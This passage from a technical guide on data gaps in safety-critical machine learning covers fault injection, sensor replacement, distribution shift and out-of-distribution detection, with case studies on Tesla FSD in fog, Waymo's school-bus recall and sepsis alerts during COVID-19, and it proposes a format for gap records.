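The detector finds 391 signs with the old camera and 385 with the new one, a loss of 1.5 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval runs from a gain of about 0.5 points to a loss of about 3.5. A standard test would therefore find no significant difference, but that does not show that the cameras are comparable. If the team had decided beforehand to accept a loss of no more than 2 points, the trial would be too small to show whether the loss is within that limit.

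The team should also look at the 11 signs that only the new camera missed. If 9 of them were in fog or darkness, the new camera would have a serious weakness that the average doesn't show. The trial therefore needs enough signs in the difficult conditions listed in the team's table, including combinations such as fog with a partly hidden sign.

This evidence fits under the claim in the AMLAS safety argument that the test platform adequately represents the operational one. The example is only illustrative, but its statement about the camera, as written, is a hypothesis for the team to test.

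### Injecting faults into recorded data

Engineers can test how a model handles degraded sensors by altering recordings from healthy ones, a technique called fault injection. This is faster than waiting for sensors to fail and avoids damaging them on purpose, which may be dangerous. Engineers add a chosen fault to labelled windows of the recordings, run the unchanged model and count its errors. They repeat this with larger faults until the model no longer meets its requirement.

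For the single-sensor detector, the team would add an offset to every reading and increase it in small steps. If the plant can tolerate a miss rate of 10 per cent per window, the detector passes until the sensor reads 0.05 bar high. Further runs could cover noise, frozen readings and gaps of different lengths. The team should also test faults during rapid load changes, because a fault that is harmless at constant load may matter when the true pressure is changing.

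Paterson and colleagues describe a similar procedure for fog. The team adds more and more fog to test images until the stop-sign detector falls below its required score. In their illustrative graph, this happens once the fog setting passes 0.5. The team can then argue that the detector is robust enough if normal operation never produces fog that thick. To make that argument, the team has to know how thick real fog is at a setting of 0.5. A method called DeepCert can also prove, for each image in the verification set, that no smaller amount of fog changes the classification. Such proofs do not yet scale to the large networks that many industrial applications use.

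Calibration records link injected faults to the behaviour of real sensors. When technicians calibrate a pressure sensor, they compare it with a trusted reference gauge. If they note the error before correcting it, the records show how quickly the sensor drifts. Suppose that checks every six months found it 0.11, 0.13 and 0.12 bar high. The sensor would be drifting by about 0.02 bar a month, so it would exceed the detector's 0.05 bar tolerance after about two and a half months and stay outside it for more than half of each interval. The plant could calibrate the sensor every two months or train the detector to tolerate more drift.

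The same records can reveal gaps in the team's existing data. The team can tag each window with the time since the last calibration, use that to estimate how far the sensor had drifted, and count the windows at each level of drift. If the developers recorded their whole training set in the week after a calibration, it contains no examples of drift. If technicians adjusted the sensor without noting the original error, nobody can recover it later.

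Fault injection has limits that more computing cannot remove. Adding 50 kinds of fault to recordings of 5 leaks does not provide data on any more leaks. The engineers also have to choose the faults, so they may omit the one that occurs. Recordings also don't show how the plant would respond to a fault. If the plant's control system uses the same sensor to hold the pressure at 6.0 bar, and the sensor reads 0.1 bar high, the system will lower the true pressure to 5.9 bar. The reading will stay at 6.0 bar, so the fault will not show in it. Adding 0.1 bar to old recordings would not reproduce this, so the team would need to simulate the control loop or run a test on the plant.

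### Running old and new devices together

Before replacing a device, a team can run the old and new ones together for a while. Both measure the same conditions, so differences between their readings come from the devices or from where they are mounted. The team should compare the readings first and then the model's outputs. Comparing only average readings could miss a problem, such as a new pressure sensor that differs from the old one by just 0.01 bar on average but reacts several seconds late to every sudden change.

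Overall agreement can be misleading when the important event is rare. In a week with 9,960 normal windows and 40 leak windows, a detector using the old sensor might label every window correctly. If the same detector missed every leak with the new sensor but raised no false alarms, the two sets of outputs would still agree on 99.6 per cent of windows. The team should therefore report agreement on leaks separately. If a week of parallel running contains only 5 leaks, a controlled release of fluid or a test rig may be the only practical way to get more examples.

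Medical teams cannot give patients a second dose of radiation merely to compare two CT scanners. They can instead scan a phantom, an object built to imitate parts of the body, or study patients who need both scans for their care. A phantom can be used to measure brightness, noise and sharpness, but it contains little of the variety found in real disease, so the team still needs images from patients on the new scanner before it can estimate how many cases the model will miss.

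After the replacement, the team needs to test the model on labeled recordings from the new device. An unchanged model will get exactly the same score on the original test, because those recordings came from the old device. The limits on small samples apply again to the new recordings. Evidence from the old device can justify a smaller new test only if the side-by-side results show that it also applies to the new device.

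Makers of medical software in the United States can agree some of these tests in advance with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The plan describes the changes the maker intends, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they could create. If the maker follows the plan, it does not need a new application for each of those changes. Under FDA guidance, a plan may cover new sources of the same type of signal, which for image-reading software could mean an additional scanner.

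A useful plan for a new scanner would specify the scanner, the patients in the test and the largest acceptable loss of accuracy before anyone saw the results. If a hospital connected a scanner model that the software's maker had never assessed, the software would have the same data gap with or without a plan.

### Tesla's cameras in fog, glare and dust

Fog, glare and dust can obscure detail even when a camera is clean and working. A system that depends on cameras then has to detect that its view is poor and respond safely. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, has been investigating since October 2024 whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) does this adequately. FSD is a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. NHTSA's opening document for the investigation listed four reported crashes.

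Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). During this transition, the company introduced a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when poor visibility impairs the cameras and warn the driver. Both new and existing cars received the system through a software update.

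On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, and the estimated number of vehicles rose from 2.4 million to 3.2 million. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes an engineering analysis as the last investigative step before the agency decides what to do. The upgrade does not mean that NHTSA has found the vehicles defective.

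NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, alleges that FSD fails to detect its own degraded state in reduced visibility and to warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA has identified nine incidents so far, one of them fatal. It reports that in the crashes it has reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

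These are NHTSA's observations about particular crashes. More broadly, it concludes only that the available data "raise concerns". In the document that opened the engineering analysis, NHTSA applies that concern to the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated". It also plans to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related.

Tesla began developing the update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents, though not necessarily prevented them, if the cars had had it at the time. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

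Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labels prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The July letter asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but calculating a crash rate for fog would also require the number of miles the cars drove in fog.

Much of the July letter resembles the assessments in this section. NHTSA asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It asks which conditions the system cannot recognise, and how long the system takes to recognise the others and alert the driver. It also requests any reduced-visibility tests from before or after the move to cameras alone, and comparisons between versions. If Tesla tested the old and new sensor arrangements in the same fog, the results would be direct evidence of what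 removing radar changed.

The letter also covers changes to the software that processes camera data. Tesla claimed in 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation that glare causes. NHTSA asks whether Tesla adjusted the detection system's thresholds because of that technique. A threshold that suits one form of camera data may be wrong for another. NHTSA also asks about changes that reduced false detections and unnecessary braking, and whether they made the system miss more real hazards. As with the leak detector, fewer false alarms could mean that the system has improved or that it has become less sensitive.

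NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September, instead of 12 August, to submit eight of its answers (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published after a separate crash on 13 October, still describes the case as an engineering analysis. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active in that crash, nor have they linked the crash to poor visibility.

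The extension did not cover the request about data, so that answer was due on 12 August. For two versions of the system that detects poor visibility, NHTSA asks for the size of the training, validation and test sets and the number of instances of fog, glare and airborne dust in each. It also asks when Tesla expanded or changed the data, and how many correct and incorrect detections each version made. A count near zero would be strong evidence of a gap, but a large count could be misleading, because a thousand images of fog might all come from one morning on one road. NHTSA has also asked for ten randomly selected examples of each condition that triggers the system, which would probably make it obvious if most of the fog images came from a single drive.

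## Conditions that appear after the data were collected

A count of fog images, such as the one NHTSA requested from Tesla, describes a data set at the time of the count. The roads, hospitals and plants where AI systems are used keep changing, so a data set that covered every relevant condition at release can develop gaps later, even if its records stay the same.

### How a complete data set falls behind

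Some conditions are new everywhere. No hospital had records of COVID-19 before the end of 2019, and street images from 2015 show hardly anyone on an electric scooter. Other conditions already existed but became part of the intended use only later. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a car designed for American roads and then imported to Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layouts differ. They also mention rain or fog heavier than the designers anticipated. A changing climate could bring such weather to a site where nothing else has changed.

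Changes in practice are easier to overlook because the building and equipment look the same. If a hospital's cleaning robot starts delivering medicine as well, it will encounter new situations even in the same corridors. Similarly, if the leak detector's plant ran at full load throughout the recorded week and later starts running at half load overnight, the detector could face conditions that are missing from its data.

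Moving a model to a new location may expose it to many unfamiliar conditions at once. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), describes a vision model that detects fires in an auxiliary building with no safety role. Plant operators might be tempted to reuse it in a room full of safety equipment, where the operating conditions could be unlike any in its training data.

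### The same input with a new right answer

Let x be an input and y its right answer. The probability of meeting a particular pair is:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

Here p(x) is how often an input occurs, and p(y|x) is how likely each answer is to be right for that input. If only p(x) changes, the model receives an unfamiliar mix of inputs but the old answers still hold. Hodge and colleagues call this covariate shift, and their example is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. They use the term concept shift when only p(y|x) changes, so the inputs look the same as before but some of the right answers are different.

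In September 2023, Wales lowered the default speed limit on most lamp-lit streets from 30 to 20 miles per hour. Lamp-lit streets with no speed sign looked the same before and after the change, so a model that had learned to infer a limit of 30 from them would have been wrong from then on.

The leak detector could fail in the same way. Suppose 2 per cent of the plant's windows show slow seepage from a pump seal, and the engineers have always labelled these windows "no leak" because the seepage was within the permitted limit. The plant then lowers the limit, so they now count as leaks. The share of windows with leaks rises from 0.4 to 2.4 per cent, and the detector misses at least five-sixths of these leaks.

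Comparing inputs can't reveal that the right answers have changed, because the pressure readings have the same distribution as before. A monitor that compares this month's readings with last month's will raise an alarm only as often as it would if nothing had changed. Monitoring the model's outputs alone doesn't help either, since an unchanged model gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Detecting the change requires comparing those outputs with the new right answers.

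A third possibility is that some answers become more or less common, while the cases with each answer look the same as before. As pipes age, for example, leaks might become twice as common but look no different from earlier ones. This is label shift in its formal sense. Once the team knows the new share of leaks, it can adjust the model's probabilities with the correction for resampled training data.

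### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of COVID-19

Real events often change the inputs and the answers together, and it can be hard to tell how much of each has happened. Hospitals had this problem in early 2020 with the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts that the model would generate at a fixed threshold, with at most one alert per patient per day. Their data ran from 3 November 2019 to 25 April 2020, and they lined up the hospitals by the week of the first COVID-19 case:

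| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the rise in the last column occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with fewer and sicker patients. The cancellations cannot explain the whole rise, because even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 would be only 14 per cent. The total number of alerts also rose by 43 per cent, so staff had more alerts to deal with, whatever the cause.

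Wong and colleagues did not check which patients had sepsis, so their figures cannot show whether the model became less accurate. COVID-19 made many patients severely ill, so the extra alerts may have been correct. The model may also have mistaken the fever and rapid breathing of COVID-19 for sepsis, in which case the same inputs now called for a different answer. The number of alerts could be the same in either case. Wong and colleagues add that even correct alerts might have been a poor guide to treatment, because many hospitals had designed their sepsis response for bacterial infections.

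The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported that there were too many. With hindsight, simply monitoring the share of patients with an alert could have given an earlier warning. That share stayed between 8.5 and 9.6 per cent in every week up to the first case, then reached 10.6 per cent one week later. The daily number of alerts was still within its usual range that week because the hospitals were emptying, so a monitor on the raw count would have missed the change until the following week.

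The study is useful as a record of how quickly a new disease can change what a deployed model does. It covers one model over less than six months, so it cannot be used to judge how accurate today's sepsis models are.

### Comparing recent inputs with reference data

To watch for data drift, a team chooses reference data, such as the test set or data from the first months of use. It takes a recent batch of inputs and measures how much the batch differs from the reference, for example with the KL divergence or Cramér's V. It raises an alarm if the difference is larger than the usual variation between batches.

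The choice of reference can hide slow changes. If the plant compares each month with the month before, a slowly drifting sensor will never look unusual. A fixed reference will eventually reveal the drift, but if the recorded week was in summer, it will also make every winter look like a new condition.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested this kind of monitoring on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020. Their model used 91 features, including blood tests and imaging reports, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. Comparing 91 features at once is difficult, so they passed the records through a classifier and compared the distributions of its outputs instead. They repeated this comparison with a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time.

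An analysis of the pandemic period as a whole showed no shift because it averaged over too long a period. A moving window revealed one in April 2020, during Ontario's first wave and lockdown. The method also detected shifts when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests. These shifts mattered because the model became worse at ranking patients with respiratory disease by risk. Its score fell by 0.12 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

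A third change produced no alarm. Two of the hospitals had switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which doctors use to detect heart damage. The new test may have had little effect on the predictions, or the monitor may have failed to detect that effect. A monitor that compares outputs can detect a change in the inputs only if the change affects the outputs.

### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

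Comparing batches may reveal a change that affects many inputs, but a self-driving car must also detect when the object currently in front of it is unlike anything in its training data. An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags inputs that score above a threshold. Hodge and colleagues divide these detectors into filters, which are part of the model, and wrappers, which are separate programs around it. Filters are more efficient, while wrappers provide a more independent check.

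One common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the average of the training data while allowing for the way its features normally vary together:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average input and Σ describes the spread of each feature and the correlations between them. Suppose the plant's pressure and pump speed have a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. If both are one standard deviation above average, d² is about 1. If pressure is one standard deviation above average and pump speed is one below, d² is 20, although neither reading is unusual by itself. A threshold of 5.99 would flag the second case, but it would also wrongly flag 5 per cent of ordinary inputs if the readings are normally distributed.

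Other detectors use the model's confidence and flag an input when no answer gets a high probability. This takes little computation, but it fails whenever the model gives a wrong answer a high probability, as the single-sensor leak detector did with a reading of 5.0 bar. Others use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary inputs. It usually rebuilds unfamiliar inputs badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

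None of these methods is reliably best. Hodge and colleagues report a comparison of several confidence-based scores in which none did best across all data sets and models. All of them perform poorly on inputs that are close to the training data but differ in meaning. For example, a new road sign may share its shape and colours with familiar ones, and a detector that uses shape and colour would probably accept it. Hodge and colleagues also cite a test of 20 detection methods in which errors in the training labels clearly reduced performance.

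An unfamiliar input is not necessarily dangerous, and Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "out of distribution" as if it meant "unsafe". One of their examples is a ground robot whose training images all came from buildings with white ceilings. Black ceilings may make its model highly uncertain, although ceiling colour has nothing to do with avoiding obstacles. Assuming that a familiar input is safe is a worse error. A model can fail on an input that closely resembles its training data because it learned that part of the data badly, and a detector that checks only for unfamiliar inputs will give no warning.

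### Why nearly all the alarms can be false

A detector that catches 95 per cent of new conditions and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of ordinary inputs sounds useful. If new conditions make up 1 input in 1,000, this is what happens over a million inputs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New condition | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary input | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| Total | 50,900 | 949,100 | 1,000,000 |

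Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms (about 1.9 per cent) are correct. At one window a minute, the plant's detector would raise about 73 alarms a day, of which only one or two would be correct. To make half of the alarms correct, the team would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to just under 0.1 per cent while still catching as many new conditions.

Sepsis models have the same problem, even though sepsis is much more common. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, sepsis occurred in 3.3 per cent of hospital stays. The model caught 62 per cent of those cases and correctly gave no alert in 87.6 per cent of the other stays, but only 14.5 per cent of its alerts were right, or about six false alerts for every true one.

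The team can reduce false alarms by responding only when three windows in a row are unusual. If false alarms are independent, three ordinary windows in a row will trigger a response about once in 8,000 times. A lasting new condition will still trigger one 86 per cent of the time. At these rates, about 87 per cent of the alarms would be right. In practice, the cause of a false alarm often lasts into the next minute, so the improvement would be smaller. The team would also miss any condition that lasts less than three minutes.

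Counting the alarms can be more informative than investigating each one. The plant should expect about 72 false alarms in an ordinary day. If a new condition suddenly affects 5 per cent of windows, the daily total will rise to about 137. A condition that affects 1 window in 1,000 adds only one or two alarms a day, too few to distinguish from ordinary variation.

The catch rate of 95 per cent is also less certain than the false-alarm rate. Engineers can measure false alarms on ordinary recordings, but they have no examples of conditions that have not appeared yet, so they must estimate the catch rate using substitutes. Hodge and colleagues note that the results depend heavily on which substitutes the testers choose. A detector that recognises 95 per cent of snowy images may catch far fewer images of a new kind of vehicle.

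### Checking outcomes and listening to operators

Outcome checks can find changes in the right answer that input monitors cannot. The team saves each model output, adds the true outcome when it becomes known, and tracks the error rate over time. If the plant's engineers inspected 149 windows chosen at random over several months, they would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the seepage windows the detector now gets wrong. They would probably find none if they inspected only the windows that raised an alarm, because the detector labels seepage "no leak".

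Outcome checks are slow. A prediction about the next two weeks takes two weeks to check, and records may take longer to arrive. The predictions can also affect the outcomes. If an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient who then recovers, the record may make a correct alert look like a false one.

Reports from operators can come sooner and don't require a list of features to monitor. The nurses in Michigan could notice that the sepsis model was interrupting them too often without knowing how it worked. But operators may welcome a detector that stops raising alarms, as with the pressure sensor that reads high, so their reports cannot replace checking cases in which the model raised no alarm.

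### From a true alarm to a retrained model

When an alarm looks genuine, the team should first confirm what has changed. Engineers can look at the original recordings, inspect the sensors and check the software that connects the sensors to the model. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a software module that assumes temperatures are in Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. Retraining the model on those temperatures would build the mistake into it, whereas correcting the units would solve the problem.

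If the condition is real and relevant, the team opens a gap record and decides whether the system can stay in use during data collection. Michigan paused its sepsis alerts. A plant might use its leak detector only at full load, and have operators monitor the pressure themselves at other times, until it has enough recordings from half load. The team then collects new examples and counts them by separate event, as it did for leaks.

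How to combine old and new data depends on what has changed. If only the inputs are different, the old examples are still correct and the team can add new ones to them. If the right answers have changed, some of the old labels are wrong. About 200 of the leak detector's 10,000 windows, for example, would show seepage but be labelled "no leak". If the team added 200 similar windows labelled "leak", the model would learn from equal numbers of contradictory examples and could do no better than give each window a leak probability of about 50 per cent. The team has to relabel the old windows first, in the test set as well as the training set. Otherwise, a correctly retrained detector would score about 2 percentage points lower on the old test because some of its right answers would be marked wrong.

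Retraining can also make a model worse. In a paper that they state is neither a requirement nor formal guidance, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that retraining "poses risks such as overfitting or introducing new biases", and advise choosing the data and evaluation methods carefully. Overfitting means that the model learns accidental details of its examples, which is more likely when there are only a few examples of a new condition. Experience in Toronto supports the regulators' warning. When Subasri and colleagues retrained their model for too long on recent patients, it overfitted and also lost some of what it had learned from earlier ones, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. Further training on patients from community hospitals consistently made a model worse at academic hospitals.

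Retraining still helped overall in their simulation, and updating the model when a shift was detected worked better than updating it at fixed intervals. They report that the updated model's ranking score was 0.44 higher than the unchanged model's during the pandemic. Since the score cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model would have scored 0.56 or below, close to guessing, yet they report scores between 0.75 and 0.87 for it on the main groups of diagnoses. It is plausible that the updated model did better, but the size of the gain should be checked before anyone relies on it.

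Developers therefore need to test a retrained model on the old conditions as well as the new one, with separate results for each site and each hazardous condition. The out-of-distribution detector may need retraining too, or it will keep flagging a condition that the model can now handle. Hodge and colleagues add that a lasting shift requires developers to revisit the operating domain and the safety case, because both describe the system as it was before the change.

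### Waymo's cars and school buses

A recent American case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a fix has worked. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says that the agency opened an investigation of Waymo's driverless cars on 17 October 2025 because of media reports. Drivers in much of the United States must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says that Waymo's cars would sometimes stop or begin to stop, then set off again too early. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the fault affected software from a release on 20 August 2025 onwards. An update may therefore have introduced it.

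Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November. A week later, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to the company, mentioned 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented. The district wanted Waymo to stop driving at the times when children were getting on and off its buses. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that Waymo refused. By January, cameras on Austin's buses had recorded at least 22 incidents. In The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*, Waymo said that it had worked with the district to collect data on different light patterns and conditions, and that its performance had improved since the update.

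One later incident involved a human mistake. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. More training images of school buses would not have corrected the assistant's answer, though they might have made the question unnecessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating this and similar incidents to determine their probable cause.

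In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA's *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses* reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo had completed the update. NHTSA has not yet identified the cause, so it is not known whether missing data played a part. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to the Bot Mutiny blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

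The later incidents show that the update did not end the problem, but it may still have had an effect, even though most of the incidents came after it. About three months passed between the first affected release and the completed update, and almost 12 months between the update and the new inquiry. At a constant rate, about 80 per cent of incidents would have come after the update. This comparison is rough because it ignores school holidays and changes in the number of cars on the road. Investigators would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered before and after the update, and how often they failed to wait in each period.

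## What a gap record contains and who must keep one

A team can keep figures like these in a gap record, a written entry that describes one data gap and the result that would count as fixing it. European Union law will soon require makers of high-risk AI systems to identify certain gaps, but it does not prescribe a format for recording them.

### The fields and the reason for each

There appears to be no standard form for a gap record. These 14 fields cover what an engineer would need to recognise the condition, judge it, act on it and know when the work is finished:

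| Field | What to write | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | A measured quantity with limits | Two people can agree on whether an example shows it |
| Kind of gap | Absent, under-represented or poorly understood | More data can fill an absence or a shortage but cannot settle a dispute about labels |
| Data set and version | Name, version and recording dates | A later version may have filled the gap or opened another |
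| Data affected | Training, validation or test | Gaps in training data make errors more likely, and gaps in test data hide them |
| How the team found it | A count, a failed test, an incident or an operator's report | The same method may reveal related gaps |
| Independent examples | The number of separate events, devices or sites | Many windows from one event look like more evidence than they are |
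| Exposure | Share of operating time, with the source of the estimate | The same miss rate does more damage in a common condition |
| Linked harm | The hazard that an error could lead to | Some errors cannot hurt anyone |
| Model behaviour | Test results in the condition, or "not tested" | A model may cope with a condition it has never met |
| Treatment | The work the team has chosen | Others can check whether it suits the kind of gap |
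| Limits on use | What operators must do or avoid in the meantime | The system may stay in service while the gap is open |
| Owner | One named person | A whole department can easily leave the work to someone else |
| Review trigger | An event or date that reopens the entry | Equipment and operations change |
| Evidence for closure | A result that the team sets in advance | Nobody can lower the standard once the results arrive |

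"Not tested" is a useful entry because an empty field could mean either that the model performed adequately or that nobody tested it. Similarly, a team that has not counted the examples should write "unknown", because zero means that someone counted and found none.

### Two entries for the leak detector

The leak detector's developers might fill in the fields for the drifted pressure sensor and the replaced pump as follows. The entries use the earlier figures for the single-sensor detector and assume the new pump runs for 30 per cent of operating time.

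| Field | Drifted pressure sensor | Replaced pump |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Sensor P1 reads more than 0.05 bar high | New pump model running, with normal pressure near 6.2 bar instead of 6.0 |
| Kind of gap | Absent | Absent |
| Data set and version | Plant recording, version 1, one week | Plant recording, version 1, one week |
| Data affected | Training and test | Training and test |
| How the team found it | Calibration log: the recording began just after a calibration | Maintenance log: the plant installed the pump after the recording ended |
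| Independent examples | 0 | 0 |
| Exposure | About 58% of operating time: the error passes 0.05 bar 2.5 months into each 6-month calibration interval | 30% of operating time, from the pump's running log |
| Linked harm | A leak continues without an alarm and injures someone nearby | The same |
| Model behaviour | With an offset added to the recording, the detector misses 4 of 40 leak windows at 0.05 bar and 11 of 40 at 0.12 bar; all 40 come from 5 leaks | Not tested on real leaks; calculated to miss 59% of leak windows if leak pressures also rise by 0.2 bar |
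| Treatment | Calibrate every two months | Record leaks with the new pump, stage more on a test rig, and retrain |
| Limits on use | If a calibration is late, operators check the pressure against a second gauge | While this pump runs, operators monitor the pressure themselves |
| Owner | The instrument engineer, by name | The process engineer, by name |
| Review trigger | An error above 0.05 bar, a longer calibration interval, or a new sensor or firmware | Any missed leak, or a change of pump or pump speed |
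| Evidence for closure | Errors of no more than 0.05 bar at six calibrations in a row | The retrained detector catches 29 out of 29 separate leaks that it did not train on |

More frequent calibration would keep the sensor within the range that the detector tolerates, but it would not add examples of drift to the data. The gap would be harmless only as long as technicians kept to the schedule, so the team should mark the entry "controlled" instead of deleting it after the sixth calibration.

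The team needs new data for the new pump. If the plant has 5 leaks a week and 30 per cent of them happen while that pump is running, the team will need a little over 19 weeks to record the 29 leaks that can support a claim that the miss rate is below 10 per cent. It will need more leaks for training.

The entries should also refer to each other, because someone who read only one would greatly underestimate the danger. If the sensor reads 0.12 bar high while the new pump is running, leak readings are 0.32 bar above the detector's expected values, and the detector misses about 92 per cent of leak windows.

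A vague entry for the same sensor might read: "Drift is not well represented. Risk: medium. Action: collect more data. Owner: data team." An engineer could record another 10,000 windows in the week after a calibration and mark the entry as done. The new windows would contain no more drift than the old ones, but nothing in the entry would show that the work had failed, because it doesn't specify how much drift to look for, which sensor to check or what result to reach. It also gives no basis for the "medium" rating, which could be a calculation or a guess.

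### Datasheets, data cards and the AMLAS log

Many developers already document their data. In 2021, Gebru and colleagues proposed that every data set should come with a datasheet, like those that manufacturers supply with electronic components. According to the summary in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a datasheet covers why the data set exists, what it contains, how its makers collected, processed and labelled it, what it is and isn't suitable for, and how they will distribute and maintain it. Data cards hold similar information in a form meant for working teams, and model cards do the same for trained models.

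A good datasheet contains several fields of a gap record, including the version, the recording dates and the number of devices, but not all of them, because it describes the data set and not a particular use of it. For example, an accurate datasheet for a set of German road signs would not list the British signs that are missing. The datasheet template reproduced in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) includes a question about "a specific gap that needed to be filled", but "gap" there means the need that led someone to create the data set, not a condition the data set lacks.

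AMLAS includes a data generation log in which developers record how they collected, processed and augmented their data, and why. The stop-sign team would record that it removed German signs, merged the wildlife warnings and added synthetic rain. This log is closer to a gap record because the team works from data requirements for a specific use. However, it covers only what the team did, so it would omit any condition that nobody considered. Under AMLAS, developers justify any mismatch between the data and the requirements in a separate document, the data validation results. Such a justification could become a gap record once the team adds exposure, an owner, a review trigger and the evidence needed to close the gap.

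### A public catalogue of gaps

Climate Change AI's *Data Gaps (Beta)* is a public list of missing or inadequate data that hold back machine learning on climate problems. The organisation compiled it from desk research and interviews, with support from Google DeepMind, and anyone can propose a new entry or an update. It sorts the gaps into six categories, which only partly match the three kinds of gap used here:

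| Category | Meaning | Nearest kind of data gap |
|---|---|---|
| Wish | The data set does not exist | Absent condition |
| Obtainability | People cannot easily find the data or get access to them | None |
| Usability | The data are scattered, badly formatted, poorly documented, too large or legally restricted | Mostly none |
| Reliability | Someone needs to check the quality or origin of the data | Poorly understood condition |
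| Sufficiency | The data have too little volume, coverage or detail, are out of date, or lack important variables | Absent or under-represented condition |
| Miscellaneous | Other problems, such as those that arise from combining data sets | Depends on the case |

The difference comes from the catalogue's purpose. Climate Change AI wants researchers, data providers and funders to fill the gaps, so it matters whether data exist but require a slow approval process to access. A safety engineer cares more about what a particular model will do without the data. The catalogue's categories describe data sets rather than deployed systems, so they do not cover a model's behaviour or the harm an error could cause.

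The obtainability category can still help a team choose a treatment. If another plant has years of recordings from the same pump model, a data-sharing agreement might fill the gap faster than waiting 19 weeks for leaks. The take-off model that had no air temperature is an example of missing variables, one of the sufficiency sub-types.

*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) defines a gap differently, as any difference between the coverage a data collection claims for a language and the quality of the evidence available for it. One of its categories is double counting, in which several apparently separate data sets turn out to be new labels on the same original text. Cutting 5 leaks into 40 windows creates the same problem, which is a good reason to trace examples to their source before recording how many are independent.

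### How completely developers document their data

Most of the evidence on documentation concerns public data sets. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) examined 602 papers that introduce mostly popular data sets. On average, the papers contained 19.2 of the 30 fields in Croissant, a format for machine-readable descriptions of data sets. A language model labelled 500 of the papers without human checks, so the results for the papers people checked are more reliable. Of 88 such papers in the study's test group, 85 stated limitations and 68 discussed biases, but only 24 gave the period in which the data were collected.

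That last figure matters because a team needs the recording's date to tell which conditions arose after it. Only 11 of the 88 papers documented missing data, and this field seems to be mainly about missing values. For example, the entry for one well-known set of reading questions records that 2.6 per cent of them were marked unanswerable by at least one extra worker, but it doesn't describe kinds of question that the set leaves out.

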